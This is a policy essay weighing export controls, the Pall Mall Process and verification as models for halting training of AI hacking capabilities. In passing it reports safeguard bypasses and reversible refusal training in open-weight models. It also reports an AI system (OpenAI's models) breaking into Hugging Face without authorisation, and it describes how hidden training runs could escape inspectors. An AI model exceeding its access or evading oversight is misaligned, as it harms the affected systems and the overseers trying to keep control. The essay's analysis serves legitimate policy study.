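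Rediscovery makes this argument stronger. Suppose that keeping a flaw for a year produces intelligence worth V, that a rival has a probability r of finding it in that time, and that the rival would then do damage worth D at home. Ignoring theft, keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if V is greater than r × D. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, the damage would have to exceed about 17.5 times the value of the intelligence before disclosure was the better choice, but at 50 per cent it would only have to exceed twice the value. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed after RAND's study that if rediscovery was rare enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. By the same reasoning, a board that believes AI has made rediscovery common should disclose most of what it now keeps.

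Agencies may not see it that way, because they get the intelligence while other people bear most of the damage. WannaCry, for example, hit the health service of Britain, one of America's closest allies. An agency also knows what it would lose by disclosing a flaw but can't see the attacks that disclosure would prevent.

This is a better argument for disclosure than for a halt. A government could report every flaw it found and still want stronger models to find more of them, and Hathaway herself calls for sustained investment in automated repair. Disclosure also helps a country's own companies even if no rival does the same. A country that stopped training on its own would still face the models its rivals built, so the case for restraint supports a halt mainly when those rivals stop too.

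## What export controls and the Pall Mall Process achieved

Governments have made two main attempts to restrain the international trade in hacking tools. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added certain kinds of spyware to its list of goods that need an export licence. In 2024, Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, which has produced voluntary rules for governments and companies. Neither was designed for AI, but both had to restrict attackers' tools without hindering defenders. A trigger for halting AI training would have to do the same.

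### How Wassenaar defined intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and nearly all EU countries. The members keep a shared list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member requires its exporters to get a licence before sending a listed item abroad. Britain and France proposed the 2013 additions to the list, according to Learn Export Compliance. In 2011, journalists had reported that Western companies were selling surveillance tools to Arab governments accused of serious human rights violations.

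The members agreed to define intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, in order to extract data, change data or take control (Bromley and Maletta, 2025, *Export Controls and Spyware*).

The members listed the systems and programs that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself, according to slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement, because every piece is different and because anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border might otherwise be breaking the law. The definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which programmers use all the time.

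The export controls apply to the system a police force uses to infect a phone and read its messages, but not to the program installed on the phone. According to Just Security, the drafters were targeting commercial products like FinFisher and tried to separate them from exploits. They relied on surveillance products needing a lot of human work and supporting software to build. AI is reducing that difference because agents now do some of this work for attackers, as in the Russian and activist campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026.

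### Why researchers opposed the American draft

The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015 and invited comments until 20 July (Federal Register, 2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions, according to The Government Contractor. The department said the controlled technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

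Security researchers objected because they often have to explain an exploit to a software maker in another country. Under the draft, that explanation might have counted as technology for developing intrusion software. For example, an American company that had worked out how to exploit the PHP flaws of 2026 might have needed a licence before explaining the exploit to a maintainer in Germany.

Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that the draft was too broad and vague and would damage American cyber-defence companies. The digital rights group EFF complained that it could cover fuzzing and vulnerability reporting. Britain had implemented the same Wassenaar text without affecting either.

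Some campaigners against spyware thought the alarm was exaggerated. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) cited a clarification from the department and argued that the rules did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. Access Now, another digital rights group, thought the controls were poorly understood, partly because the definition is separate from the list of controlled items. Some critics probably did mistake the definition for the control. But the department's own notice had mentioned vulnerability research, and a researcher who misjudged the rule could have faced prosecution, so many would sensibly have kept quiet about a flaw.

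The United States never brought the draft into force. In 2017, Wassenaar's members added notes exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls. The exemptions depend on the purpose of a transfer, so a company might need a licence to sell a technical file to a foreign police force but not to send the same file to the maker of the flawed software. The notes did not explicitly exempt exploits or the tools professionals use to test clients' networks.

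The United States published a new rule in the Federal Register in October 2021, and it took effect the following March, more than eight years after Wassenaar's decision. An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send items for legitimate security work to most destinations without a licence. The department's export bureau, BIS (2022), still had to publish questions and answers about it, including one on sharing controlled technology to disclose a flaw.

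Whether export controls cover exploits remains unsettled. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) report in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* that some governments now consider exploits covered, and that one official made an exception for those connected with disclosing a flaw. This is close to the reading that Privacy International rejected in 2015.

### Consensus, national licensing and China's absence

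Wassenaar's members can change the list only by consensus, so any one of them can block a new control. This has been a particular problem since Russia, a member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025, the EU got around this by adding items to its own list that the multilateral groups had not adopted.

Each government also decides for itself which licences to grant. Greece, for example, admitted that it had let Intellexa export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Members tell one another when they refuse to license a dual-use export to a non-member, but others may still approve a similar sale.

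China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its absence has mattered less because at least 22 other non-members, including Israel, use the Wassenaar list or the EU list based on it. Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies that make surveillance tools and found that 95 per cent were in countries that apply the controls. They warn that they had fewer sources on China and Russia, so the true share is probably lower. China's absence would matter much more in an agreement on frontier AI, because a Chinese model was already near the state of the art in mid-2025.

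Export controls also apply only when something crosses a border. A hacker for hire who breaks into an email account for a foreign client may never export anything. Some spyware companies let customers use their software on a remote server without downloading it, and countries disagree about whether that is an export. AI developers sell access to their models in much the same way.

### What the Pall Mall Process asks of states and companies

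Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process at a conference in London on 6 February 2024. It deals with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a term that officials have said mainly covers spyware, hacking services and the trade in vulnerabilities and exploits. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta joined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. The companies whose products had been linked to abuses did not take part in the launch (Martin 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*).

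Governments agreed *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* in Paris in April 2025. Unlike Wassenaar's controls, it covers governments' own conduct. Supporters commit to using intrusion tools only for lawful purposes and to licensing exports only for a specific user with a legitimate purpose. They also commit to having a process for evaluating the software flaws they discover, as the American and British agencies already do. The code states that export controls should not hinder legitimate security work, which seems to be a response to the dispute over Wassenaar.

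The code describes itself as "voluntary and non-binding". Of its 47 practices, 17 commit a government only to "exploring" something, such as opportunities to exclude irresponsible companies from public contracts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that the code does not prohibit governments from buying high-risk spyware, or require them to tell a software maker when they buy or exploit a zero-day.

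According to CyberScoop's *Voluntary ‘Pall Mall Process’ seeks to curb spyware abuses*, 21 countries signed at first. By March 2026, 27 had signed, including the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea. China, Russia, Israel and India had not.

The last two absences matter most for the spyware trade. Bromley and Maletta found 43 companies that make spyware, including 11 in Israel, 9 in Italy and 5 in India. Of the 43, 15 (35 per cent) are in the 27 countries that signed the code, while 41 are in countries that apply the Wassenaar or EU list.

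On 11 November 2026, the Pall Mall Process produced guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools. Fourteen governments endorsed them at a conference attended by 43 countries, including the United States, according to Martin. The guidelines contain something close to a trigger, since companies are supposed to stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. This low standard of proof should favour caution, but each company judges the risk itself and faces no penalty for ignoring it.

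| Instrument | Condition | Decider | Activity stopped | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar controls | A listed item is about to leave the country | National licensing authority | That export, if the authority refuses a licence | National law |
| Pall Mall code for states | Risk of irresponsible use | Each government | Exports, purchases or use, as the government sees fit | Voluntary |
| Pall Mall guidelines for industry | Credible risk of serious misuse | The company | Sales and support | Voluntary, with no penalties |

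Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that civil society groups had wanted more, including mandatory kill switches. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that no real mechanism existed for reporting what countries had done. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is keeping its promises. Two months earlier, Amirfar (2026) had argued in *Tackling Spyware Abuse* for a binding, enforceable framework.

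### Has the spyware trade shrunk?

European licensing figures show that the Wassenaar controls have stopped some sales. In 2017, EU countries refused 13 licences for systems connected with intrusion software and granted 16, a refusal rate of 45 per cent. For equipment that intercepts mobile phones, they refused 20 and granted 168, a refusal rate of 11 per cent. Officials seem to have been unusually suspicious of intrusion software that year, though the numbers are small and the published data don't identify the products. The data also exclude companies that didn't apply because they expected a refusal, and companies that exported without applying for a licence.

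Some companies may have moved to escape the controls. FinFisher reportedly shifted its spyware work to offices in countries outside Wassenaar, but it became insolvent in 2022. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four of its former managers with exporting surveillance software without a licence. Other companies stayed, and one European maker of network surveillance systems saw an advantage in being regulated, because its government might give it more political and economic support.

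The strongest evidence of an effect comes from American measures against named companies. In November 2021, the Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it. The department added four Intellexa and Cytrox companies in 2023, and in 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies connected with Intellexa. Bromley and Maletta write that these measures are widely credited with significantly affecting their targets. NSO was still trying to get off the list in 2025, which suggests that the listing harms the company.

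It is hard to say how much of the damage the listings alone caused, because the White House also restricted government purchases of commercial spyware in 2023, and an American court found NSO liable for hacking about 1,400 WhatsApp users' devices. But the listings had a clear advantage over Wassenaar, because officials could act against a company after its tools had been misused without first getting 42 countries to agree on a technical definition.

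The spyware trade has survived export controls and the Pall Mall Process. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes a market of 435 connected entities in 42 countries. In October 2026, Apple sent spyware warnings to iPhone users in 99 countries, according to *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* (Starks, 2026). That headline refers to infections, but *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that nobody had confirmed any. The warnings are good evidence that the market still has customers, but they don't show whether it is growing, since Apple may have become better at detecting attempts. Nobody knows how large the market would have been without the controls.

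### Lessons for a training trigger

Wassenaar's original definition described techniques that both attackers and defenders use, so the members later had to add exemptions based on purpose. A training trigger could only partly copy that solution. A licensing officer can ask who will receive an exploit and why, but a training run has no recipient, and the same run may produce a model that both repairs and attacks software. The trigger's drafters would have to exempt particular activities instead, such as safety tests.

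Drafters should also consult security researchers before countries agree on the text. The United States held its consultation about a year and a half after Wassenaar members had fixed the wording. By then, the Commerce Department could reinterpret the definition but could not change it without going back to the other members.

A second choice is whether governments will bind only companies or also themselves. Wassenaar's controls restrict what a country's companies sell abroad but don't stop its police and spies from using the same tools at home. In 2023, a European Parliament inquiry found that some governments had used spyware on critics and opponents for purely political purposes. The Pall Mall code covers government use but relies on promises that nobody checks. A training trigger that applied only to companies would have the same gap as Wassenaar, because a state could continue training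 in its own laboratory. If the trigger also applied to states, somebody would need the right to inspect them, which neither Wassenaar nor the Pall Mall code provides.

Wassenaar's members took four years to add the two exemptions, even though the subject was fairly narrow. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. If every change to an AI threshold required consensus, the threshold would therefore be out of date most of the time. A technical body that can amend the tests, as in MIRI's draft treaty, looks much more practical.

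Officials can also keep a rule current with a catch-all control, which lets them require a licence for something that isn't on the list. The EU introduced one for surveillance tools in 2021, but Bromley and Brockmann had found no reported use of it by March 2026. They suggest its conditions may be too narrow, because the item must fit a definition and may also have to be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights. Britain's version depends mainly on the customer, and a British official told them it had stopped or controlled some exports of surveillance technology. A general power to stop "worrisome" training runs might go unused for the same reason as the EU's control, unless the treaty gave inspectors a simple test for using it.

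### Where the comparison fails

Export controls and the Pall Mall rules deal mainly with the transfer and use of tools that already exist, so an official can examine the product, the buyer and the destination. A training halt stops work on a model before anyone has tested it, so the official has to infer its abilities from those of an earlier model.

Spyware is also a separate product, so governments can drive a spyware company out of business without much harm to anyone except its owners and customers. A frontier model's hacking skill comes with its coding skill, because both depend on understanding how programs work and fixing what fails. A developer can train the model to refuse attacks, but it can't remove the underlying skill as easily as NSO could delete an exploit. Halting training would also delay better tools for programmers and scientists. If a side effect on vulnerability research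 was enough to defeat the American draft of 2015, a training halt would face far stronger opposition.

The phrase "specially designed" in the Wassenaar controls would probably exclude general-purpose models, much as similar wording limits the protocol on blinding lasers. The controls might cover a version built for security work, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, but miss later general models that are more capable. Removing the phrase would extend the controls to those models, but also to a lot of harmless software.

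Export controls are also based on the assumption that the danger begins when a tool is transferred. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any such transfer, so a licensing officer would have had nothing to review beforehand.

Export controls of this kind would work much better on the sale of a trained model's weights to a foreign buyer, because the weights are a file with an identifiable recipient and a government could block the sale while a halt was in force. But the controls would not stop an open-weight release, because the Wassenaar list generally exempts software already in the public domain.

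## Who would have to stop, and for how long

Open-weight releases also complicate a training halt. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can find software flaws and write exploits for them. A halt that bound only American companies would have left Z.ai free to train it. Even a worldwide halt would now leave copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's computers, and those people could train it further unless someone stopped them too.

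### What attackers would keep

Any halt leaves attackers with the models that already exist. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests but failed against Claude. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. Stronger refusals might not have helped much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people who have a model's weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

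Attackers could also build better software around existing models, which requires no frontier training run. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, the Chinese security firm 360 said in June that it had matched Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools.

Spending more computing power on each attack helps too, but less than using a better model. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit-writing tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Tripling the time raised GLM-5.3's total by 24 per cent and Mythos 5's by 36 per cent, but GLM-5.3 still completed fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two. This is decent evidence that halting training would hold back some offensive capability.

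However, extra attempts are becoming very cheap. According to AISI, a long run on one of its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. A halt might lower prices further by freeing chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts research on new capabilities from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent, which would let it run its existing models about 2.7 times as much.

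### How soon others would catch up

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on its index of cyber tests, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best closed models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both scored 171.

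| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model or period it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Not given | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 or 4.5, depending on the test | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | March to April 2026 | 6–7 months |

A US government assessment agrees with AISI's lower figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February.

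Epoch AI's figure looks longer partly because Epoch measured back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Z.ai announced the model about four to five months after the closed models it resembles, which is close to AISI's result. The gap in general ability may be shorter still. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December.

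If only closed developers stopped, and the frontier stayed at GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, open-weight models would match it in about May or June 2027, assuming a lag of six to seven months. A year-long halt would then give open-weight developers roughly five months to overtake the closed ones.

This forecast assumes that the followers would maintain their pace after the leaders stopped, but they may not, because some of them learn from the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's output, and in June the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. This argument is stronger for overtaking American companies than for catching up with them, because Chinese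 companies could still distil the existing American models, which would remain on sale.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. *America First* starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and examines whether the country could slow progress alone. A slowdown by the United States alone might work against a rival trying to take the lead, but it would do less to stop one that only wants to reach last spring's level of hacking skill.

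A single number also leaves out large differences between skills. GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8 on CyberGym), but it scored much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4 per cent against 78.0 on ExploitBench). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the index's scores are based on only a few tests, and AISI says it can't predict from its own results whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jump that closed ones made in April.

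The forecast also depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's release by about two weeks for safety work, and a researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen believed it was the first Chinese developer to publicly cite safety as a reason for a delay. Governments could ask for longer delays. If Chinese companies kept their best models private, criminals would have to wait for access, but Chinese intelligence agencies might not have to.

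A halt has to cover reinforcement learning on models that already exist, including open-weight models held by people who didn't build them. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in the two months between the two announcements. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model card adds that the skill developed faster than the company expected. A halt on pretraining alone would not have prevented these gains.

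### When could training resume?

Most proposals so far are vague about how a halt would end. The obvious conditions for ending one are proven safeguards, installed patches, a fixed date, or the agreement of other countries, and each suits a different danger.

Requiring proven safeguards before training resumes suits the danger that a model will attack someone from inside the laboratory, because testers can try to break out of the developer's containment and the developer can fix whatever fails. The condition works less well for misuse, especially with open-weight models. An open-weight developer would probably never resume training if it first had to show that nobody could remove the model's refusals.

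Waiting for patches would protect the public more directly, but writing a fix isn't enough. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published in their code but not yet sent to users. Even a user who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so if 99 per cent of them had a fix, about two million still would not.

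A halt that lasts until software flaws are patched would need to list those flaws on the day it begins. Otherwise the condition for ending it could never be met, because there will always be more flaws to patch and maintainers are already falling behind. The need for time to patch is a better reason to delay a model's release than to delay training its successor.

A fixed period is the easiest condition to check because nobody has to judge a safety case. Companies can also plan around the end date. But developers might spend the time buying chips and preparing one very large training run. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the first models after a year's halt could be a much bigger step than usual. A rule limiting the size of the first runs would reduce this problem.

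International consent matters most when rivals distrust each other, and its effect depends on the default if they disagree. If training stays stopped until every country agrees to resume, a country that is behind can refuse until it has secretly caught up. If training resumes unless every country agrees to extend the halt, the country that is ahead can end the halt whenever it likes. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the default could determine whether countries reach a deal.

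The most workable arrangement is probably a fixed pause, perhaps three months long, after which any developer whose containment has passed an outside test can resume training. A fixed end date keeps a rival from using the test to block training permanently, while developers still have to pass the test rather than simply wait out the pause.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Satellites can find big data centres, and inspectors can visit them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a laboratory's staff could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide.

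Hacking skill is harder to police. Suppose a state used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight model on 10,000 attempts to break into a simulated network. At AISI's price of $46 for a long run with GLM-5.2, the attempts would cost $460,000. The state would also pay for updating the model and might need more attempts, but the total would still be trivial for an intelligence agency. The state could do the work in a modest data centre that nobody had thought to inspect.

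Testing the result is just as easy to conceal. Other countries' instruments pick up the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion, but a cyber range is a room of computers that run ordinary software and need no outside connection. A country could learn that its model had become much better at attacking power stations without anyone else knowing it had run a test.

Inspectors who found the training run might not be able to tell what it was for, because a company could honestly record it as security research.

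Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland considers this necessary for almost any restriction short of switching the chips off. The obvious way to cheat is to use unmonitored chips, and a small run needs few of them.

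Another approach is to let data centres run approved models but not train any. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes how inspectors could repeat a sample of the calculations, or ask for a mathematical proof that the computers had done only permitted work. Lui cautions against relying on this approach alone. Checking that training stays within a limit is technically harder, but would let some training continue.

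Reinforcement learning makes the run-only approach harder to enforce, because much of it consists of running a model on tasks, which is what an approved data centre does. The centre could produce the practice attempts and send the records to a small hidden site that updates the model. Inspectors would have to track where the output went as well as what the chips were doing.

None of these tools is ready for a treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, compare approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and find that they vary in maturity.

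A treaty can avoid part of the problem by separating the condition that triggers the halt from the activity that inspectors check. A model's result on a hacking test could trigger the halt, and inspectors would then look for any large-scale training, which they have some chance of detecting. The halt would be much broader than the danger that triggered it, and small training runs would still escape inspection.

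### What two rivals stand to gain

A small example with invented numbers shows why neither country would want to stop alone. Suppose a country gains 4 points by training, through better products, defences and intelligence. Each country also loses 3 points for every country that trains, including itself, through escapes, thefts and stronger attackers.

If a treaty exempts security services, a country that halts keeps training models for them. This training adds 3 points to that country's result and subtracts 2 from both countries' results. Each pair in the table shows country A's result first and country B's second.

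| | No exemption | Security services exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| A halts, B continues | −3, 1 | −2, −1 |
| A continues, B halts | 1, −3 | −1, −2 |
| Both continue | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without an exemption, each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and end up with a payoff of −2, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a one-sided slowdown fails.

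A penalty for cheating can change the result. If its rival halts, a country gains 1 point by training in secret, so a 5-point penalty deters it when the chance of getting caught is above 20 per cent. The penalty could be the trade restrictions that Salib suggests the United States threaten. The country still has to believe that its rival will halt. Wagman (2026) makes the same point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, and thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

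The exemption removes the temptation to cheat, since when its rival halts, a country gets −1 whether it halts or continues. That might persuade governments to sign. But the treaty now gains each country only 1 point instead of 2, and inspectors can't enter the exempt sites. A government could move a company's forbidden run into one of them, and both countries would gradually return to −2 while appearing to comply.

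The case for halting alone depends on how much A's halt would reduce the harm from B's training. The table assumes no reduction, but the harm would fall if B copies a lot from A. With these numbers and no exemption, A would do better by halting alone than by letting both continue if its halt cut that harm by more than a third, from 3 points to below 2. Nobody has measured this effect. A government that puts the harm from each country's training below 2 points would rather everyone continued, so governments may first disagree about how dangerous the training is.

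### Where the diplomacy stands

AI companies have started asking for shared rules on slowing down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses new commitments that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would seek compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and that it wanted mandatory safety rules in the United States.

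Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also warned against frontier safety becoming "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. That was a reasonable description of the market, but GLM-5.3 was already close to April's best closed models at hacking. A slowdown that ignored open weights could last only about as long as open models lagged behind closed ones.

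On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether it works, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

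The accord also says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. This covers the break-in at Hugging Face, which the Beijing red line would have covered only if the losses were serious. It does not cover intended hacking, so a company could still train a model to attack networks for the government. The auditor reports problems and the board committee makes sure that someone fixes them, but the accord does not oblige a company to stop training.

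Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it adds no legal requirements, and no Chinese company signed it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future laws without saying what they would contain.

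The United States and China have discussed something narrower than a halt. Reuters reported in early September that the two governments were preparing talks for the middle of the month, ahead of a summit on 24 September (*US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, The Jerusalem Post). One source said the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed attacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. A White House official denied that any such meeting was planned for mid-September. Salib was still explaining in October how to reach a deal on slowing AI, so the summit evidently hadn't produced one.

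Sharing information about attacks is a sensible first step, because either country can stop if the other cheats. It would also help with attribution, which is slow when attackers use another country's model. But each side would have to decide whether to report attacks by its own intelligence services.

Britain is aiming for a wider group. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact has an advantage over most of the earlier statements because the G20 includes both the United States and China. Disclosure and independent checks could supply the evidence for a trigger, but the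 proposal doesn't include a halt. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI law, so the compact may delay binding rules at home.

### A joint halt or limits on release?

Supporters of a joint halt want more time to bring AI under control. The Center for American Progress argues that control can't keep up with AI's abilities otherwise, and that the United States and China could create that time together. The supporters' case gets stronger as open-weight models take less time to match restricted ones. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and its partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a comparable open-weight model arrived about five months later. Each new restriction on release gives defenders another few months at most, whereas stopping the training of stronger models would keep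 the next level of skill from appearing at all.

Supporters of release limits and security rules can reply that the dangerous skill is already public. Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep that skill from malicious users. On that view, the urgent work is to prepare the targets by updating software faster, improving monitoring and taking old equipment off the internet. These measures help against existing models and don't require China's agreement or a way to inspect secret training.

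The security rules could apply to developers too. A regulator could require isolated test environments, protection against theft and a working off switch before any large training run. These rules would reduce the danger inside the laboratory with much less disruption than a halt. A company that failed to meet them would have to stop until it did.

This second case is better for the misuse of today's models, because a halt can't take GLM-5.3 back and checking for small hacking runs may be impossible. But the case for a joint halt is harder to rebut for models much stronger than today's, because containment has already failed at several companies and a release limit has no effect until training ends.

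Release limits also need to cover open weights if they are to last. That would be contentious because defenders use open models too. When Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI break-in in July, American models' guardrails blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A delay of several months would preserve much of that benefit if vetted defenders could use the model in the meantime. Z.ai used a shorter version of this arrangement, delaying release by two weeks while giving security partners early access.
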